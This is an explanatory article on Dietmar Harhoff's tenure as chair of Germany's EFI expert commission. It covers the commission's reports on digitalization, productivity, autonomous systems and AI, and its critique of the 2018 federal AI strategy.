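# Dietmar Harhoff and the EFI reports on digitalization and artificial intelligence in Germany

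## What is the EFI, and what did its reports under Harhoff say about digitalization?

The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation, or EFI) is a panel of six professors that advises the German federal government. Since 2008 it has delivered a yearly report on Germany's research, innovation and technological performance. The economist Dietmar Harhoff chaired the commission through the February 2019 report. Digital technology became a main subject during his tenure, filling one of the four core chapters in 2014 and three of the four in 2016.

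### How the commission works

The reports go back to 22 June 2006, when the Bundestag, the federal parliament, changed how the government reports to it on research. From 2008, the government had to submit an assessment written by independent scholars, who are responsible for its content. The terms, reprinted at the front of EFI's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2014* (2014), provide for a full report every second year and a short one in between. In practice, a report comes out every year, always under that same title. On 23 August 2006, the government decided to set up the commission, according to EFI's *Mission statement*. The EFI homepage now gives 2011 as the founding year, although the first report appeared in February 2008.

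Under its mandate, the commission describes the German research and innovation system, compares it with those of other countries and with its own past, and recommends what to do. It is also meant to bring together different disciplines, including engineering and the natural sciences, but its membership has been narrower. In 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2019, five of the six members held chairs in economics, business or innovation management, and the sixth, Harhoff, worked at a research institute for innovation and competition. None held a chair in computer science. As a result, the chapters on digitalization are strongest on markets, skills and incentives.

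A small office in Berlin and assistants at the members' institutes help draft the reports, and research institutes supply background studies. For the 2014 report, for example, DZHW (2014), a research centre for higher education, compiled education indicators and worked with a Göttingen institute to examine how the relationship between university study and vocational training was changing. The 2014 report has a chapter on that question. For the 2018 report, the members also travelled to Silicon Valley to interview people.

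Harhoff and colleagues gave EFI's eleventh report to Chancellor Angela Merkel on 28 February 2018, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI) presents Annual Report 2018* (2018). They handed over the twelfth a year later. The research ministry forwards each report to parliament, and the government responds in writing, either in a separate statement, as it did for the 2015 report, or within a larger publication. The reply to EFI's *Gutachten 2017* was due in a progress report on the High-Tech Strategy, the government's general innovation programme, and the reply to EFI's *Gutachten 2018* in a general report on research in May 2018. Commission members sometimes present their arguments in parliament as well. Uwe Cantner (2017), an economist from Jena, submitted the short version of the *Gutachten 2017* to a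 public hearing of the Bundestag's research committee in June 2017.

The commission hands out no money, makes no rules, and cannot compel a minister to act. For example, it repeatedly called for a tax credit for research spending. In 2014 it regretted that the new coalition had dropped the idea. It called for the credit again in 2016, asked in 2018 that the government "finally" introduce it, and in 2019 pressed for it "once again".

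Harhoff is an economist of innovation and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. He was already chairman when the commission signed its report of 26 February 2014, and he last signed as chairman on 27 February 2019. Monika Schnitzer, an economist at the University of Munich, was his deputy throughout. All six members sign each report, so its judgements are joint and not necessarily Harhoff's own. Views attributed to him alone come from interviews or quotations under his name.

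### Digital business and the digital state

In 2014, the commission called information and communication technology (ICT) "one of the central weak points" of the German innovation system, and a damaging one because so many other industries depend on it. The commission linked the weakness to a loss of skilled people. German companies, above all in ICT, were moving research abroad in search of top specialists, often to the same countries that were already attracting scientists and inventors away from Germany. The two movements reinforced each other. The new coalition had promised a "Digital Agenda", and the commission asked it to specify what the agenda would contain.

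Two years later, EFI's *Gutachten 2016* shifted its concern from technology to business models. New intermediaries were placing themselves between manufacturers and their customers. By controlling access to customers, such intermediaries can dictate terms to manufacturers, which make up most of German industry. Cloud computing and big data analysis were making this easier. The commission wanted the Digital Agenda turned into an ambitious strategy for new sources of income, with more venture capital and a stock-exchange segment for growing companies. It treated computer science as a new key discipline, to be taught at every level of education. It also welcomed the EU's new data protection regulation, "despite all controversies", though many in business saw it mainly as a burden.

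The sharpest criticism in the 2016 foreword is that German politics, across policy as a whole, was too intent on defending established strengths. Later reports repeat this criticism, and it is probably the closest the digital chapters come to a thesis. The commission was less worried about jobs. It pointed to the experience of the 1980s and expected the German labour market to cope well with the adjustment.

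In 2010 Germany's federal, state and municipal governments set out to make the country's e-government, meaning public services handled electronically, an international benchmark by 2015. The commission reported in 2016 that they had missed the goal and that Germany was clearly behind other countries. It said this deprived citizens of better services and technology firms of a large public customer.

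In 2017 the commission gave digital change a chapter of its own and attached goals for 2025 to its advice, among them a leading international position in digital infrastructure, as EFI's foreword to the *Gutachten 2017* sets out. It repeated the list in EFI's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands* (2018). Germany should:

- spend 3.5 percent of gross domestic product on research and development,
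- place at least three universities among the world's top 30,
- double venture capital to 0.06 percent of gross domestic product,
- catch up with the five leading nations in digital infrastructure,
- double the share of public funding that goes to digitalization,
- take a pioneering role in e-government.

The commission insisted that such goals must be concrete and verifiable. Most of these are, but the last is not, and it sounds much like the e-government goal of 2010, which the commission had just said was missed.

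The 2018 report gave more definite practical advice. It called Germany "not competitive" in broadband networks faster than 50 megabits per second and said the new government should aim well beyond that speed. A constitutional amendment and a new law on online access to public services had recently cleared the way for central e-government portals. The commission wanted the government to use these portals to improve services and open up public data, so that start-ups and established firms could build new products with it. It also wanted copyright, data protection, consumer and competition law adapted, preferably at European level. The rules should make it easier for newcomers to enter the market and should not protect existing business models.

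### Skills, universities and blockchain

The commission set out its evidence on skills in its 2018 chapter on digital education. At the end of 2016, 70 percent of German companies in one survey complained of a growing shortage of IT specialists. They had 51,000 vacant IT posts, about 20 percent more than a year earlier. The commission thought even this figure was an underestimate, because official statistics did not yet count data scientists as an occupation.

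It traced the shortage to the schools. German pupils met computer science in lower secondary school at the earliest, if their school offered it at all. The commission compared this with Britain, where "Computing" had been taught from primary school since 2014, replacing an older subject that mostly covered office software. Companies and the BBC had helped supply British schools with small programmable computers. Germany had a similar device, the Calliope mini, but by early 2017 only the Saarland, one of the smallest of the sixteen states, was using it throughout the state.

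The commission cited a study that put the cost of proper IT equipment for German schools at 2.8 billion euros a year. The planned federal programme, the DigitalPakt Schule, offered five billion euros over five years, a little more than a third of the need, and had not yet started. The commission called for adequate funding and for hiring people from other professions as teachers, since regular teacher training would take too long.

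The commission also found weaknesses in vocational training, universities and company boards. Fewer than 15 percent of apprentices in IT occupations thought that what they learned at vocational school matched their work well, and the latest review of those occupations had not yet included machine learning. Some degree courses at Germany's elite universities taught no software, databases or algorithms, though the commission had only examples of this, not statistics. It cited the University of California, Berkeley, as a model, where students of any subject can take an introductory data science course without prior knowledge. The commission also counted executive board members at large listed German companies and found that 23 of 448, or 5.1 percent, had a degree or training in IT. Four out of five of these companies had no such person on the board. This is a rough indicator, since managers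 can understand digital technology without a degree in it, but it supports the commission's suspicion that top managers too rarely took responsibility for digital change themselves.

The commission recommended teaching digital skills from primary school, including IT content in every apprenticeship, and teaching programming, data science and machine learning to students of all subjects. Because the states are mainly responsible for education in Germany, the commission urged them to use a recently relaxed article of the constitution that allows the federal government to help finance universities.

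EFI's *Gutachten 2019* devoted a chapter to universities. The universities the commission surveyed considered digitalization very important, but their progress did not match that importance, especially in teaching and administration. The commission partly blamed how universities govern themselves. It proposed a dedicated lump sum for digitalization, which would at least spare universities from paying for it out of their ordinary budgets.

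In the same report's chapter on blockchain, unlike in the others, the commission thought Germany was well placed. A blockchain stores data with many parties at once, so that no single institution controls the record and nobody can alter it unnoticed. The hope was that this would weaken the hold of dominant companies on data-driven markets. In Stifterverband's *Chancen neuer Technologien nutzen* (2019), the press release on the chapter, Harhoff said that Germany had a promising position and that politicians should take advantage of it. The commission asked for a strategy that would identify legal obstacles, test solutions in "regulatory sandboxes" (trial zones with relaxed rules), and train officials so that companies would get reliable answers. It conceded that most applications were still experimental, so the case for urgency rested on what experts expected of the technology.

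### Why had productivity grown so slowly?

All this advice assumes that digital technology makes an economy more productive. But by 2018, productivity in rich countries was growing more slowly than before, even though computers, the internet and smartphones had become widespread. The commission devoted a core chapter of its 2018 report to this puzzle.

The measure in question is total factor productivity, or TFP. It relates everything an economy produces to everything it uses for the purpose: labour, physical and intangible capital, energy. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

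TFP growth = growth of output − weighted growth of all inputs

If output rises by 2 percent in a year and the inputs, each weighted by its importance in production, rise by 1.2 percent, the remaining 0.8 percent is TFP growth. Economists commonly interpret it as technical progress because more work or more machines cannot explain it. But it includes everything the calculation leaves unexplained, including measurement errors.

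In Germany, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year in 1960–1964 and by 0.8 percent in 2010–2014. The same inputs would yield twice the output after 25 years at the earlier rate, but only after about 87 years at the later one. TFP growth in the United States, Britain and Japan also slowed again after a faster period that lasted until about 2004, and it had recently declined even in China.

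The commission used a 2016 study by Elstner and colleagues to find out where in the economy the gains were missing. They divided German industries into those that produce digital technology, those that use a lot of it without producing any, and the rest. The producers had accounted for about half of all TFP growth since 2005, though they made up just under 5 percent of value added. The heavy users' contribution was negative between 2000 and 2010 and small in the most recent years, 2010 to 2013. If industries are weighted by value added, productivity must have grown roughly twenty times as fast among the producers as in the rest of the economy.

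The commission read the gap as a sign of slow diffusion, meaning that the technology was spreading slowly from the firms that make it to the firms that could profit from it. The producers had not stagnated like everybody else, as they would have if digital technology had stopped improving. The users had bought the equipment, since the study defined them that way, but they had not yet turned it into higher output. The commission saw three kinds of obstacle: employees without the necessary skills, missing complements such as fast broadband and reorganised workflows, and law written for an older economy. It acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence that skills explained the slowdown.

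A study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, fits this reading. It found that firms at the technological frontier kept raising their productivity while the gap between them and less productive firms widened. One would expect this pattern if new methods reached the best firms but did not spread to the others.

The commission also considered rival explanations, including that the productivity slowdown is a measurement error. Gross domestic product leaves out much of the value of free digital services, and statisticians struggle to separate price increases from quality improvements. The commission accepted that these problems exist but argued that they are too small to explain the whole slowdown. For measurement error in the digital industries to explain everything, their real revenues would have had to be five times higher than recorded, and their labour productivity would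 have had to grow by more than 360 percent in eleven years. Even the most generous correction, which puts a price on the time people spend online, recovers only a third of the missing growth. This evidence is less conclusive about the productivity gap between producers and users of digital technology. Quality is especially hard to measure in services, so if statisticians miss improvements there, the industries that use digital technology will look less productive than they are, and some of the evidence for slow diffusion will be the result of measurement error.

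The commission gave little weight to the pessimists' argument that the easy inventions have already been made. Pessimists could cite an American study in which research productivity, measured as TFP growth per researcher, falls by about 5 percent a year. The commission objected that the early counts of researchers are unreliable and that TFP growth is a poor proxy for the number of new ideas. It preferred to count patents, and found little sign in them that ideas were running out.

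This is the weakest step in the chapter. Patent applications from Germany and other large European economies had stagnated since the financial crisis, while those from China, Japan and the United States grew strongly. Across the OECD, research spending kept rising after 2005, but patent applications did not keep pace. The same pattern would appear if ideas were getting harder to find. The commission suggested other reasons, such as a shift towards innovations that firms cannot patent, but it did not show that these explain the decline in patent applications relative to spending.

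Market power is the most serious alternative to slow diffusion as an explanation for the fall in productivity growth. Another American study found that the margin between prices and production costs had been rising since about 1980, and that the fall disappeared once the study accounted for this. Digital markets tend to be dominated by a few firms because a service becomes more useful as more people use it. The commission found a possible German counterpart in the share of companies that had introduced at least one new product or process within three years, which fell from almost 56 percent in 1999 to 35 percent in 2015. This could mean that there was less innovation or that the same amount was happening in fewer firms. The commission leaned towards the second explanation but said the data did not yet allow a final judgement.

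These explanations call for different remedies. Training and broadband help firms that want to adopt a technology but cannot. They do little for a newcomer that a dominant company keeps out of the market, which is a problem for competition law. The OECD study does not settle which explanation is right, because it ties the widening gap between firms to both growing market power and slow diffusion.

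The commission concluded that the slowdown had several causes and that slow diffusion was an important one. It remained optimistic on the whole, partly because productivity figures had been poor predictors during earlier technological upheavals too. To address several of the possible causes, it recommended protecting basic research as the source of radical innovations, helping new technology spread, and keeping markets open to new firms. It also wanted the Federal Statistical Office and the Bundesbank, the central bank, to help develop better measures of growth, productivity and innovation.

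## How did the reports judge Germany in robotics, autonomous systems and AI against the US and China?

The commission's 2016 report had a core chapter on robotics, *Robotik im Wandel* ("Robotics in transition"). In 2018 the commission widened the subject to autonomous systems, meaning cars, buildings, factories and machines that can run without a person in control. EFI's website groups both chapters with the 2019 chapter on the government's AI strategy.

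The 2018 chapter compares Germany with the United States and China field by field. The commission concluded that Germany had a competitive base in autonomous vehicles but trailed the market leaders in other fields, while other countries were giving AI a high priority. The figures behind this assessment are less clear-cut.

### What counts as autonomous

EFI defined an autonomous system as one that uses algorithms and AI methods to solve complex tasks on its own, learns from data, and can act in unfamiliar situations largely without human intervention. The commission distinguished this from ordinary automation with a six-level scale for driving. At level 0, a person does all the braking, accelerating and steering. At level 2, the car does these things but a person has to watch it constantly, and at level 3, the person can stop watching but must be able to take over. A level 4 car needs no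 driver under particular conditions, such as on a motorway. The commission called driving autonomous only at level 5, where nobody drives from start to destination. It thought the scale would work for other fields too.

When an autonomous car approaches a stop sign, its cameras, radar or laser sensors record the surroundings. Perception software detects an object in the images and labels it a stop sign. The car's learning technology then plans a stop at the sign, and its control technology breaks the plan down into instructions, which the actuators turn into braking and steering. Another component, self-regulation, keeps adjusting the system so that it also works in new places. AI methods matter most where the surroundings have little structure, so the commission expected autonomous systems to advance only as fast as AI did.

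The commission asked acatech (the German academy of engineering), DFKI (the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence) and the engineering institute Fraunhofer IEM to assess the technology. *Studie "Autonome Systeme"* (Dumitrescu, Gausemeier and colleagues, 2018) covered seven fields: mobility, industrial production, smart homes, hostile environments, health, energy and agriculture. The commission concentrated on the first four.

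The study included a survey of 69 experts, 37 from Germany and 32 from abroad, on the state of the technology worldwide. Nearly two thirds of them considered sensors and actuators highly developed. They rated perception, learning, self-regulation and communication much lower, and the commission inferred that these needed much more research. Industrial production was the only area in which a majority believed that systems had already reached level 4 or 5, but most experts expected level 5 systems to be ready for the market within ten years, or by about 2028.

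This is informed opinion, and some of those who gathered it had a stake in the answer, since DFKI and Fraunhofer are partly funded by public research money. In its announcement of the study, acatech also called for targeted training in system design and integration. That fits the stop sign example, where a fault in any one part can make the others ineffective.

### Germany's research record

To compare countries in basic AI research, the commission counted papers at the most important AI conferences from 2007 to 2016, using calculations by Harhoff's Max Planck institute. Researchers in the United States wrote 6,412 of the 12,953 papers, almost half. Germany had 684, slightly fewer than Britain and slightly more than China, which had 639. About 9.5 percent of the German papers were among the most-cited 10 percent, compared with 11.4 percent of both the American and the Chinese papers.

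The commission called this a solid foundation. The level of output supports that, since Germany has only about a quarter of the population of the United States, but the trend does not. Between the first five years and the second, the number of papers grew by 35 percent worldwide, 26 percent in China and 58 percent in France. In Germany it rose only from 336 to 348, and the German share of the world total fell from 6.1 to 4.7 percent. The commission acknowledged that Germany's competitors were growing faster, but its heading for these figures, "well positioned", is generous.

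German AI research was also concentrated in a few places. Two areas, Tübingen/Stuttgart and Berlin/Potsdam, produced about 40 percent of the papers.

The commission hired a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology to compare countries in the fields of application. For *Autonomous Systems*, Youtie, Porter and colleagues (2018) searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for papers from 2002 to May 2017. They also searched the Derwent index, which covers more than 40 patent offices, for patents up to 2016, and used the Patstat database to find what those patents cited. The table gives their counts, with each country's share of the field and its rank.

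| | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart homes, papers | 326 (5.5%, 7th) | 701 (11.9%, 2nd) | 912 (15.5%, 1st) |
| Smart homes, patents | 27 (0.5%, 6th) | 545 (10.1%, 3rd) | 3,138 (58.0%, 1st) |
| Smart factories, papers | 627 (16.5%, 2nd) | 613 (16.1%, 3rd) | 654 (17.2%, 1st) |
| Smart factories, patents | 352 (6.9%, 5th) | 890 (17.4%, 3rd) | 913 (17.9%, 2nd) |
| Autonomous vehicles, papers | 2,022 (7.0%, 3rd) | 5,648 (19.4%, 1st) | 4,760 (16.4%, 2nd) |
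| Autonomous vehicles, patents | 554 (9.2%, 5th) | 1,347 (22.3%, 2nd) | 914 (15.2%, 3rd) |

Youtie and colleagues separately counted papers and patents on vehicles for hostile environments, such as the deep sea, nuclear plants and battlefields. German authors contributed to nearly 5 percent of the papers, and German organisations held 7 percent of the patents.

From 2011 on, Germany published more papers on smart factories than any other country, but other researchers cited them less than that volume would suggest. Germany had 37 papers among the most cited tenth, against 118 for the United States and 108 for China. Youtie and colleagues thought the German lead probably reflected Industrie 4.0, the German programme for networked manufacturing. One of the most prolific German authors on their list worked at the head office of Südwestmetall, an employers' federation, which suggests that the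 count includes some commentary on the programme as well as engineering research.

Germany had fewer than half as many papers on vehicles as China but slightly more among the most cited tenth, where Germany had 250, China 229 and the United States 947.

Youtie and colleagues also reported that Germany was less strong in data analysis and machine learning. This would matter a lot for AI, but the evidence for machine learning is thin. In smart factories, the finding is based on 46 papers, about six of which had a German author. In vehicles, Germany's share of machine learning papers was 9.2 percent, higher than its share of vehicle papers overall.

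All these numbers depend on search terms, because no journal category or patent class covers autonomous systems. Youtie and colleagues searched for words such as "smart" and left out "automated", which can also describe remote-controlled machines. Their "autonomous vehicle" figures describe mobile robots in general, and only partly cars. iRobot is among the companies with the most patents in this category, with 84, and one of the category's most cited papers is about a nanorobot that carries molecules.

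Papers are also weak evidence of whether anyone can build and sell a product. Patents are better evidence, since a company has to pay for them, but they leave out whatever it keeps secret, such as its software and training data.

### Two patent counts that disagree

The commission based its favourable verdict on vehicles mostly on patents, though Germany is only fifth in the table above. It used a different measure: transnational patent families, meaning groups of applications for one invention that aim at protection beyond a single country. For these it drew on Youtie and colleagues and on another commissioned study, by Pötzl and Natterer. The shares for 2002 to 2016 were:

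| | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 23.3% | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| Hostile environments | 18.6% | 34.0% | 2.5% |
| Industrial production | 13.4% | 35.3% | 2.6% |
| Smart homes | 10.3% | 20.1% | 15.1% |

The commission compared the German figures with Germany's 10.8 percent share of all transnational patent applications in 2015. By that standard Germany specialised in vehicles and in hostile environments, was slightly above its average in industrial production, and was about average in smart homes.

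Take Germany and China in vehicles. In the count that covers all patent offices, China has 914 patents and Germany 554, or about 1.7 Chinese patents for every German one. For the transnational count, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, in *Forschungsförderung der Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)* (2018), parliament's research service, give a total of 6,140 families:

Germany: 0.233 × 6,140 ≈ 1,431

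China: 0.048 × 6,140 ≈ 295

Now there are almost five German families for every Chinese one. China leads clearly on one measure and is far behind on the other.

Much of the explanation is that Chinese companies mostly applied for patents at home. Of the vehicle patents filed with five or more offices, 52 were German and one was Chinese. When Youtie and colleagues restricted their own search to international applications, they too found Germany ahead. Filing abroad is expensive, so it is some evidence that a company values the invention, but it is also evidence of where the company wants to sell. Chinese carmakers at the time produced mainly for their own market, so they had less reason to pay for protection elsewhere.

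This cannot be the whole explanation. Leaving out domestic patents can only make a count smaller, yet the transnational count contains far more German inventions than the count of all offices (1,431 against 554). The searches must therefore have covered different things. The commission also assigned inventions to countries by where the inventor was, while Youtie and colleagues used the country of the company that owned the patent. An invention by an engineer in Stuttgart for an American company would count as German for the commission but American for Youtie and colleagues.

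The comparison depends heavily on which patent office's figures are used. The German patent office (DPMA) reported that German owners held 42 percent of the autonomous driving patents in force in Germany at the end of 2017, and American owners 11 percent. At the European Patent Office (EPO), applicants from the United States filed about 1,400 applications for automated driving in 2017, compared with just over 500 from Germany and 194 from China.

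The evidence supports the commission's claim that Germany has a "competitive" base in vehicles. Germany is among the leading countries on every measure, though at the very top on only some. The commission's summary is less exact about other fields. It said Germany trailed the market leaders in them, but Germany came second in transnational patents on systems for hostile environments. Its research in that field was much weaker, with less than 17 percent as many papers as the United States.

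The commission was probably right to worry about China. Chinese vehicle patents across all offices rose from 95 in 2002–2010 to 819 in 2011–2016, while German ones rose from 130 to 424.

### The five recommendations

EFI wanted the Bundestag to set up an Enquete Commission, a study group of members of parliament and outside experts, on autonomous systems and AI. A government ethics commission had already dealt with automated driving, but many questions remained, including whether regulators should approve autonomous systems before their introduction or check them in operation. The Enquete Commission was to draw up principles for keeping such systems under control, link the German debate to the European one, and develop indicators for comparing Germany with other countries. In the full chapter, EFI also listed military use as a subject for it to study, but left this out of the summary.

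Public hostility was not the reason. In the commission's analysis of social media, positive German posts about autonomous driving outnumbered negative ones by three to one, compared with about two to one for posts in English. The commission also thought nightmare scenarios for the labour market had no scientific basis.

The report based its call for a national AI strategy on what other governments had announced. China wanted to lead in AI by 2030, and the city of Tianjin alone planned a fund of about 4.2 billion euros. South Korea had promised about 780 million euros by 2020. Germany had programmes in several ministries but nothing from the federal government with a comparable focus on AI research. The government adopted a national AI strategy that November.

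The commission conceded that many of the foreign plans existed only on paper. It was also hard to say how far behind Germany was, because nobody knew how much it spent on AI research. The comparison therefore relied more on declared priorities than on spending. In June 2018, the Federal Statistical Office told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that it could find no official national or international data on AI research spending.

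The commission wanted the strategy to be part of a European one, since Germany could not keep up with the United States and China alone. It recommended expanding Germany's already visible AI centres and funding their basic research well enough to keep productive researchers in the country. It also wanted scholars in the humanities and social sciences to work alongside them to spot social effects and the need for regulation early.

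The recommendation on data draws on the idea of an essential facility in competition law. An essential facility is something rivals cannot do without, such as the only harbour on a coast, and authorities can make its owner share it. The commission reasoned that the quality of machine learning depends on access to good data, so whoever controls the data may gain market power. It wanted competition authorities to step in where companies used data to keep newcomers out permanently.

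The analogy is limited because a rival can sometimes collect its own data but cannot build a second harbour where there is no room for one. A company that must share its data also has less reason to collect it. The commission's condition that there be a lasting barrier to competition partly addresses these objections, but authorities still have the hard task of recognising such a barrier early enough to matter. The commission also favoured public support for supplying test data, because private companies would provide less of it than society needs.

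An autonomous car needs software updates in whatever country it is in, and its manufacturer needs data from cars abroad. Both become difficult if each country has its own rules, so the EFI commission supported a European single market for data. It asked the German government to back the process that the European Commission had started.

The fifth recommendation was to fund all fields of application, not only those that matched the present strengths of German industry. The full chapter has a sixth recommendation that is not in the summary. It concerns the Plattform Lernende Systeme, an AI forum set up by the research ministry. EFI wanted the forum to pass knowledge on to small and medium-sized companies, and the ministry to show which part of its budget was new money.

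### Should a country fund what it is already good at?

German programmes favoured autonomous driving, followed by robotics and manufacturing. The commission warned that this could make it harder to open up new fields. It had made a similar but stronger complaint in 2016 about Germany defending its established strengths.

A good economic argument supports it. Daimler and Bosch, with 98 and 81 vehicle patents in the Georgia Tech count, had strong reasons to pay for such research themselves. Public money in a strong field may only replace private money, while the same sum could make more difference where no large company is active. Present strength is also a poor guide to which technology will matter in ten years.

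But there are also good arguments for specialising. Research teams need a certain size, and a budget spread over seven fields may be too small in each. In smart homes, all German organisations together had 27 patents, while Samsung had 297 and Google 188, so a German programme would have started far behind two of the richest companies in the world. A country with carmakers also has the engineers, suppliers and customers to turn research on driving into products.

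The commission itself used this reasoning elsewhere in the chapter. It praised Cyber Valley, a research network in the Stuttgart and Tübingen region, for building on an existing lead, and wanted to expand the AI centres that were already strong.

Specialising still has support. In October 2026, the German government announced a partnership with the chip company Nvidia. That month, in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) saw Europe's best chance of catching up in specific AI applications. In November, Bitkom (2026), the association of the German digital industry, welcomed a draft EU strategy for combining AI with Europe's industrial strengths. Its approval counts for less than the researchers' because it represents companies that would benefit.

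The commission's two positions can be reconciled. AI methods carry over from one field to another, so it makes sense to concentrate basic research where the best people are, without deciding in advance how the results will be used. This supports funding general AI research generously, but it is a much weaker argument for funding every field of application, which would still require deciding how much each should get.

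Later developments support the commission's doubts about betting on present strengths more than its remedy. In 2018 it thought that general AI, able to handle the whole range of human cognitive tasks, was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and it looked for AI mainly in cars, robots and buildings. The general-purpose language models now central to AI fall outside all seven fields. A government that had funded the seven equally would not have supported the development of these models unless it had also funded the basic research.

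## How did Harhoff judge the federal AI strategy, and how did government and press respond?

The federal government adopted a national AI strategy on 15 November 2018, less than nine months after EFI had called for one. In their February 2019 report, Harhoff and his colleagues considered the promised 3 billion euros appropriate but found many of the strategy's plans vague.

### Harhoff's own outline

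Harhoff had already set out what a strategy should contain in *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues, 2018), written with three co-authors from the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank. The paper was published in German in May 2018 and in English in July. Harhoff and his co-authors argued that the state should not bet on one technical approach, because nobody could predict how AI research would develop over the next five to ten years. They wanted it to build up what they called an ecosystem, in which researchers, start-ups, large companies and investors work closely together and different approaches compete.

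Harhoff and colleagues also estimated federal spending on AI research. The government had spent about 500 million euros over 30 years. For the roughly four years from 2018, they counted 107 million, or about 27 million a year, enough to pay roughly 335 researchers. The Vector Institute in Toronto, a single research centre, had received 131 million euros in public and private money. The German figure is a low estimate because it excludes broader technology programmes, the sixteen states and the national research foundation. They still thought it safe to say that the German government spent less than Britain or France.

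The paper called for milestones, measurable indicators and an honest analysis of Germany's weaknesses. EFI later criticised the government for leaving these out, so Harhoff judged the strategy by standards he had published before it existed. The paper also called for long-term access to powerful computing hardware. EFI's 2019 recommendations on the strategy do not mention this, although computing power has since become one of the main costs of developing AI.

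### Did the government follow EFI's advice?

In 2018, EFI asked for an Enquete Commission on AI, and by February 2019 the Bundestag had set one up, mainly to discuss social and ethical questions. EFI welcomed this and pointed out that it had suggested the idea. EFI had also recommended creating the national strategy.

This shows that action followed the advice, but not that the advice caused it. EFI traced the political interest in AI mainly to a report by the Obama administration in late 2016. China, France, Britain and Finland had since presented strategies, and the European Commission had called on member states to draw up national plans. In their agreement of early 2018, the German coalition parties had already promised to make the country a world-leading place for AI research. The government would probably have written a strategy without EFI. The case for EFI's influence is somewhat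 stronger for the Enquete Commission, because EFI had specifically proposed such a body.

The federal government addressed other points in a long reply to questions from the Greens (Bundesregierung 2019). It declined to rank fields of application because a ranking would narrow its options, which matches EFI's wish to fund all fields. The government also supported the European Commission's plan for a common data space.

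On market power, the federal AI strategy was milder than EFI's proposal for action by competition authorities. It planned criteria for "data partnerships" to help companies share data voluntarily without breaking competition law. This would have put little pressure on dominant companies that did not want to share.

### EFI's verdict on the strategy

The ministries for research, economics and labour wrote the strategy after an online consultation. It promised at least 100 new professorships, a network of at least twelve research centres and "application hubs", a research network with France, more help for smaller companies, and 50 model projects for the environment and climate. The government expected companies, research organisations and the states to contribute at least as much money as it did.

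EFI praised the ministries for working together and for including social and ethical questions. Its sharpest remark was that the government had funded symbolic AI almost exclusively until 2017, when it held a competition for machine learning centres. Symbolic AI works with rules and concepts that people write down, while neural AI uses networks that learn from examples. Publications on neural AI had already been rising steeply since 2012, when a team using it won a well-known image recognition contest.

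In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a speech to a research summit in Berlin on 19 March 2019, Harhoff compared how quickly Google and German politicians had responded to machine learning. Google had hired the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and his team within months of their publishing their results, while German politicians had taken almost four years to notice machine learning at all.

More generally, EFI complained that the strategy described too few of its measures concretely. Opposition parties raised many of the same points. The government replied to the Greens on 1 February 2019, four weeks before EFI's report appeared, and to the liberal FDP in January 2020. These replies show the government's position on each criticism, though they were not responses to EFI.

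### One hundred professorships

EFI doubted that universities could fill 100 professorships with good people while companies everywhere were hiring AI specialists. It advised spreading the money over a longer period and using some of it for tenure-track posts, which become permanent if the holder does well. It also proposed 1,000 doctoral scholarships over five years for applicants from abroad.

Harhoff was blunter in an interview with *Die Welt* on 28 February 2019, reprinted in the press review *Medienspiegel Übergabe des Jahresgutachtens 2019 der Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation* (Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb, 2019). He called the plan "completely illusory" and the market "overfished". He feared a bow wave of researchers that would pass through the system once and leave nothing lasting.

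The government had told the Greens it was confident of filling the posts. It planned to recruit experts from abroad through the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, expand teaching at the AI centres, and open a professorship programme to all universities. By January 2020 it had dropped this last plan. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020) instead lists more support for young researchers, which is closer to what EFI and Harhoff had recommended. The first Humboldt professorships were due in May 2020. The government gave no yearly targets and pointed out that universities and the states are responsible for appointments.

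Progress toward 100 AI professorships was slow at first. In July 2020 the digital industry association Bitkom published *KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, with a subtitle about the "hard road" to that number. That September the research minister gave the Enquete Commission a figure of 28, according to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag. The federal government explained that this figure included posts the states had created in connection with the federal measures, so not all were federally funded.

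According to a later question in the Deutscher Bundestag, which cites the research ministry, universities filled the hundredth professorship in May 2022. They had thus filled 28 posts in the first 22 months and about 72 in the next 20.

Harhoff was therefore wrong if he meant that Germany could not find 100 professors. But the government took three and a half years, and EFI had asked for a slower, staggered approach. EFI's main doubt was about quality, which the number of professors does not measure. Assessing it would require knowing where the new professors came from and whether they would have worked in Germany anyway.

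### Centres, timetable and indicators

EFI was sceptical about building at least twelve centres and wanted the money to go to places that were already strong. This criticism was partly misplaced, because the strategy's figure of twelve included application hubs and the government told the Greens that seven centres already existed. When asked whether it wanted to strengthen the best places or spread research more widely, the government said it wanted to do both.

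In practice, the government did much of what EFI wanted. By January 2020 it had finished setting up the research centres, all based on existing ones. The centres in Munich, Tübingen and the Rhine-Ruhr area were each to receive between 13 and 16 million euros for 2019 to 2022, or 3 to 4 million a year, compared with about 2 million a year after the 2017 competition.

The missing timetable was a more serious problem. EFI asked for a plan with dates, milestones and a budget for each measure, and for indicators of success. It also wanted an independent body to monitor the results and compare them with those of other countries. The strategy described Germany's starting position without any data, which would make later progress hard to measure.

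The government gave the Greens a list of first steps for 2019, including an observatory to study how AI affects work and society. When the FDP asked about indicators a year later, the government named none. It referred to an interim report of November 2019 and said it would probably develop the strategy further during 2020. The observatory had meanwhile been delayed until spring 2020. The government's own answers are the best evidence that EFI was right on this point.

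### Smaller companies and France

Harhoff told *Die Welt* that AI was "no longer rocket science". Medium-sized companies could already use it, but the strategy contained little about how AI would reach them. The government's main answer was a group of "AI trainers" who would contact at least 1,000 companies a year. By November 2019, 33 trainers were working from seven centres and offering free workshops, company visits and talks.

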